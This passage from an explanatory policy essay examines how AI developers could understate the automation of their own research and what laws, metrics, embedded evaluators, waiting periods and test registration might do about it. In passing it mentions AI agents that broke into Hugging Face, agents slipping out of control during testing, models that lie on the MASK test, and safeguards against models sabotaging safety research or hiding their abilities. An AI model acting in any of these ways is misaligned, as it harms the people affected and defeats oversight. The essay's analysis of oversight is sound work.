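In the EU, whether the developer broke the law depends on what it told the AI Office. If its confidential report gave the estimated acceleration factor of 1.97 and the uncertainty around it, the vague public sentence would probably not be a breach, because the AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks. If the Commission formally asked for the developer's best estimate and the developer replied "less than two", the reply would be incomplete, and the Commission could fine the developer even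 if the omission was only negligent. The developer might object that an acceleration factor describes the whole company and not a model on the EU market.

The sentence would create the most legal risk for the company in a prospectus, because buyers could challenge it as a half-truth without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. They would still have to show that the missing 0.03 was material, and the company could try to prove that something else caused any fall in its share price.

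California's older Unfair Competition Law might fit the example better than SB 53 does. It bans "fraudulent" business practices, and courts ask whether the public is likely to be deceived, regardless of the company's intent. Even a true statement can violate the law, which has no good-faith exception like SB 53's. It is harder to say whether a sentence about acceleration factors would lead an ordinary member of the public to believe anything at all.

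### Complaints and lawsuits

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, but the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking it. The February 2026 accusation concerned a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

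OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous.

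This dispute is the closest so far to a legal test of underreporting. OpenAI interpreted the rule itself, and its own finding that the model had low autonomy exempted it from a duty. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt the finding, but it doesn't show that OpenAI hid better evidence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

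In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three more breaches. OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company had instead assessed those models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control.

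OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. That reply doesn't explain why the tiers are missing. If three missing sets of tiers each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

Departures from a framework are much easier to see when the framework sets a clear numerical limit. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the same conduct today would give the attorney general a simpler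 case than one based on "dramatic acceleration".

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Public Citizen and other plaintiffs had sued under the Unfair Competition Law four days earlier, but their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks for court orders and not fines. The attorney general can also seek civil penalties, and is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit. That amount is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total can grow very large because courts can count each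 misleading message as a separate violation.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of them. The allegation concerns accidents, not research ability, and OpenAI may have had security reasons for withholding some incidents. Still, it shows what a subpoena can uncover, because the higher figure came from OpenAI's answers to the state.

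Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office.

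## Proposals for fuller reporting

Current laws leave developers largely free to decide how to measure AI research automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and research groups could start to track. Other proposals would change who sees the evidence or when a developer has to commit to a test.

All of the proposals would affect how much developers gain by understating their research automation, though not always in the intended direction. Fuller reporting usually makes understatement more likely to be exposed, but it can also give developers more to lose by reporting honestly.

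### The March 2026 metrics

Chan and colleagues argue that the existing data consist mainly of benchmarks, which cover software engineering better than the rest of research and can't show how much a company relies on AI in practice. Ten of their metrics concern the extent of automation, and the other four concern oversight, such as how often AI-written work contains defects and how often AI systems try to sabotage real research. The last column of the table gives one way a developer could make each of the ten automation metrics look low.

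| Metric | Source of the figure | A way to make it look low |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | Benchmark runs | Allow few attempts and weak tools |
| Controlled comparisons of people, AI, and people with AI | Experiments on the same tasks | Pick vague tasks that favor people |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a fixed score | Leave out the newest internal models |
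| Staff views on productivity | Surveys | Ask strict questions |
| AI's part in major decisions | A form that staff complete at each sign-off | Credit whoever signed |
| Researchers' time | Software that classifies what is on their screens | File the supervision of agents under "coding" |
| Headcount of researchers | Personnel records | Count product staff, to hide a fall |
| Use of computing power | Records of jobs on the company's chips | Label research agents as product use |
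| Computing's share of research spending | Accounts | Move the agents' costs out of research |
| Permissions given to AI | Written access rules | Publish the rules without the exceptions |

Companies would collect nearly all of these figures, because only they have the records. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources such as LinkedIn, and design the surveys and time-tracking software. Governments would set up systems to receive the more sensitive figures in confidence.

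Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that outsiders might struggle to check the companies' claims. They recommend that companies hire outside organizations to collect some of the data, using the same procedure at every company. An outside organization that ran a staff survey would at least choose the questions and see every answer.

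The figures hardest to understate come from records that a company needs for other purposes. A developer would have to contradict its own payroll to falsify its headcount, and mislead its auditors to hide part of its computing bill. Answers about AI's role in major decisions are among the easiest to distort because they are subjective. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers may want to play down that role to protect their reputations.

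Much of this reporting is already practical. METR's study of Anthropic used several of these kinds of data (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI have also published some related figures, including the share of work that Claude leads on Epoch AI's scale, but each company chose which figures to publish.

Even accurate figures could give a late warning. Most of the metrics record automation that has already happened, and progress may depend on one task that only people can do. Suppose AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the rest, mostly choosing what to try. Research can then go at most 20 times as fast as before, because the human 5% still takes as long as it did. Automating that last part would remove the limit, yet a metric of automated work would rise by only five percentage points.

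### Computing's share of research spending

Chan and colleagues define a metric that measures the percentage of a company's research and development spending that goes to computing. This percentage should rise as AI takes over work from people, because more of the money would go to chips and less to salaries. The accounts department already has both numbers needed to calculate it, and tax rules supply a standard definition of research that would help in comparing companies.

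Suppose a developer's research spending consists of $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so computing's share is 75%. The next year it spends $9 billion on computing, including $3 billion to run agents that do research tasks, and still $2 billion on the rest. The share rises to 82%. But the agents also work on the company's products, and if the company charges their whole $3 billion cost to product development, the reported share stays at 75% ($6 billion out of $8 billion). Charging the cost this way doesn't change the company's total spending, so an auditor who checked only the total would find nothing wrong.

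The metric can mislead without any such decision. If competition for researchers pushes staff and other costs up to $4 billion, the share falls to 69%, even though the agents are doing more than the year before. A huge training run raises the share without changing who does the research. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the metric alongside figures on how computing power is used, which separate training from running internal agents.

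That second metric would expose the accounting trick if an evaluator could see the underlying job records, but developers guard those closely. In 2024, many stopped disclosing how much computation they used for pretraining. Anthropic also cut short METR's check of how it divided its computing power.

### Researchers' time

A company would measure how its researchers spend their days by installing software on their computers and having an AI system sort what is on the screen into categories. Some categories cover ordinary research, such as writing code, designing experiments or reading papers. Others cover work with AI, such as instructing a coding agent, reviewing its output or finding out why it went wrong. The company would report the mean and median share of time in each category and repeat the measurement over the years.

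Reporting both the median and the mean matters. If six of ten researchers spend 5% of their time on AI and the other four spend 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 31%. A developer that published only the median would be giving a true figure but concealing how much four researchers' jobs had changed.

A more basic problem is that time spent with AI can rise and then fall as automation increases. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand. With an unreliable agent it takes four hours, three of which go on instructions and checking. With a reliable agent, the researcher spends only 15 minutes, writing the request. A low reading could therefore mean either that staff rarely use AI or that AI works with little supervision. The total time staff spend per task would distinguish these cases, but the proposed report gives only shares of the day.

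Staff may object to software that monitors their screens, and it can't record the thinking they do away from their computers. A company that wanted to report a low figure would have many defensible reasons to classify doubtful hours as coding.

Developers have an incentive to game any fixed metric in this way once something depends on it. Tests of research ability also become less useful over time. Chan and colleagues propose using several metrics together, so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. For example, if a developer relabeled its researchers' hours to hide their use of internal agents, it would still have to explain why its spending on those agents had tripled.

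### Publishing the evidence

Outsiders who see only the conclusions won't gain much from better metrics. In the September essay on transparency, Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so the field needs more evidence above all. Evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can, so that readers only have to trust them not to lie.

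Companies could then copy each other's safety practices, and scientists with no stake in faster development could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one without being noticed. This last benefit matters most for preventing underreporting, because a lenient evaluator could repeat a developer's low figure and make it look independently confirmed.

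Cotra accepts that redactions will always leave gaps, and METR's November study of Anthropic shows how large they can be.

Publishing evidence that helps rivals can also weaken the incentive to report honestly. The developer in the earlier example would lose $100 million by reporting honestly and $801 million if its underreporting were exposed, so it is better off being honest once the chance of exposure passes 12.5%. Now suppose that honest reporting also means publishing evidence worth another $100 million to rivals. Honesty then costs $200 million, exposure costs $901 million because the evidence comes out in that case too, and the threshold rises to 22%. The new rule would deter underreporting if it raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%, but not if it raised it only to 15%, which would have been enough had the evidence been worthless to rivals.

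The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, goes much further in *Plan A*, its proposal for a deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly. Cotra (2026) explains the plan's central mechanism in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Roughly, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, such as training code or model designs, and run any experiment that a researcher can run. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customer data would stay protected.

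Cotra recalls that every question for METR's Frontier Risk Report had to have an obvious connection to the risk under study, so METR couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A developer can answer such a questionnaire truthfully without mentioning the most important thing it knows.

Under *Plan A*, developers would lose most of their reason to understate how much of their AI research is automated. Rivals would already have the information, and thousands of outside researchers could compare a low figure with the experiments. A developer would still have a motive to hide work that the others might agree to ban, but it would have to conceal the research itself, which is far harder than wording a report cautiously.

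Cotra likes the idea but doubts that it will happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to reveal their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Developers might also invest less in research that everyone could copy at once, though supporters of a slower pace would not see this as a great loss. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditing.

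### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a version of that system in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for each frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

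Letting embedded evaluators see a developer's drafts, logs and meetings makes strategic underreporting more likely to be exposed and, unlike publishing everything, gives rivals no new information. The evaluators can also watch a model during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while only the company's own staff use it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work, but the point holds for research automation, since a model can speed up research for months before its release.

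The advantage of embedded evaluation depends on what evaluators may do when they find a gap between a company's internal figures and its public reports. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. If an evaluator discovers that a company reported a factor of 1.97 as "less than two" but may tell only the company, the evaluator does little to make exposure more likely.

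In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation that contains some of the missing rules. The Decoder reports that it includes civil penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient. Assignment would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill, because they could displease the company without losing future work.

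OpenAI's version so far is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, an average of at least $200 million a year. That is a heavy burden for a small developer, though the largest ones spend far more on chips. Evaluators could start more cheaply by checking the few metrics that come from existing records.

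### A wait before the next model

Amodei's speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own for each model that advances the frontier.

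This proposal could give developers more reason to understate how much a new model speeds up research. Suppose a new model would let research go 1.5 times as fast as the old one. In a 90-day wait, the developer would make as much progress with the old model as it would in 60 days with the new one, so it would lose 30 days. If the new model would double the pace, it would lose 45 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei describing another delay, of six weeks, as "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer could avoid a loss of about that size by finding that its new model was only slightly better than the last.

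The temptation to underreport also grows with the model's usefulness, so it would be greatest in the cases that worry Amodei most. A simple remedy is to delay every new model, whatever its test results, so that a developer gains nothing from a low score. Delaying minor models would do little harm, since holding back a model that speeds up research by a tenth for 90 days would set research back only about eight days. A developer might then call a new model an update of the old one to avoid the delay, but an evaluator with access to the training records could probably tell.

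Compliance with the wait is easier to check than compliance with a capability threshold, because computing logs can record which model each research job used. Checking would be harder for jobs that a company labels as safety research but that also improve capabilities.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 to investor pressure on AI companies. Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and calculates that it would add less than three months of delay over six generations of models. This is a fair criticism of the wait as a way to slow AI development, but a short wait also gives developers little reason to file a false report. At 1.5 times the pace, they would lose less than five days of progress in 14 days.

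### Registering tests in advance

In medicine, companies have long run trials and then chosen what to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared medical journals with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA receives the plans and results of trials that companies run to get a drug approved.

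| The FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Doctors who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The published versions also made the drugs look about a third more effective on average than the FDA's data did. Turner and colleagues did not establish intent, because they could not tell whether the companies had held back the other trials or the journals had rejected them.

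Researchers could measure the underreporting of drug trials only because a regulator had a list of trials made before anyone knew the results. Drug companies had reason to hide failures, but a list of that kind also exposes hidden successes, such as those of an AI developer that understates automation. In 2005, medical journals began requiring public registration of a trial before the first patient joined, and a 2007 American law made registration and the reporting of results compulsory for many trials.

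To register an AI test, a developer would file a dated plan with an independent body before running the test. The plan would have to specify the choices that can lower a score, such as the model version and how cheating is treated, and the score that would count as an alert. If the tasks are secret, the developer could file a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the task file that changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator could later use the hash to confirm that the tasks were the same, without making them public.

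Requiring developers to register test plans in advance would stop them from running several defensible versions of a test and reporting the lowest score. With five equally good versions and a standard deviation of five points, the lowest score would be about six points too low on average by chance alone. Registration would also help reveal tests that managers cancel because they expect an unwelcome result, since the register would show a plan with no outcome.

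However, AI tests are much easier to run in secret than drug trials. A trial needs hospitals, patients and months of work, whereas a developer can run a benchmark overnight and register the plan in the morning, after seeing the score. Registration would therefore need someone with access to the computing logs, such as an embedded evaluator, to check for earlier runs. A developer could also register a weak test from the start, so developers should have to justify the tools and budget in their plans.

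Plans also need room for change, because models find unexpected loopholes and graders turn out to be broken. Dated amendments that give reasons would allow this. A register also needs enforcement. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report results under US law, only 41% did so by the deadline and 64% had done so at all.

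### Confidential reporting to governments

The usual response to concerns about trade secrets is to show the evidence privately to a third party, as Anthropic already does with its outside evaluators. Chan and colleagues propose that governments privately receive four metrics: AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the use of computing power, and the share of spending that goes to computing. A government could then publish only industry-wide totals.

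Because there are so few frontier developers, even a combined figure can reveal a lot about individual companies. If three companies report what share of their computing power goes to internal agents and the government publishes an average of 20%, a company whose own share is 10% can work out that its two rivals average 25%. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. Publishing a broad range, or delaying publication by a year, would protect the companies better but give the public less information.

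Confidential reporting removes developers' fear that rivals will see their figures and, if the law shields the reports, that plaintiffs will use them in court. Developers would still have reason to fear the government, which could respond to a high figure by imposing new duties. A government that promised not to do this would probably get franker reports, but it couldn't act on them.

Confidential reports can still be false, as the false headcounts reported by French employers show. A government body that received AI developers' figures would need records to check them against, equivalent to the French payroll records. It could use job records from the developers' chips, but it would need staff able to read them.
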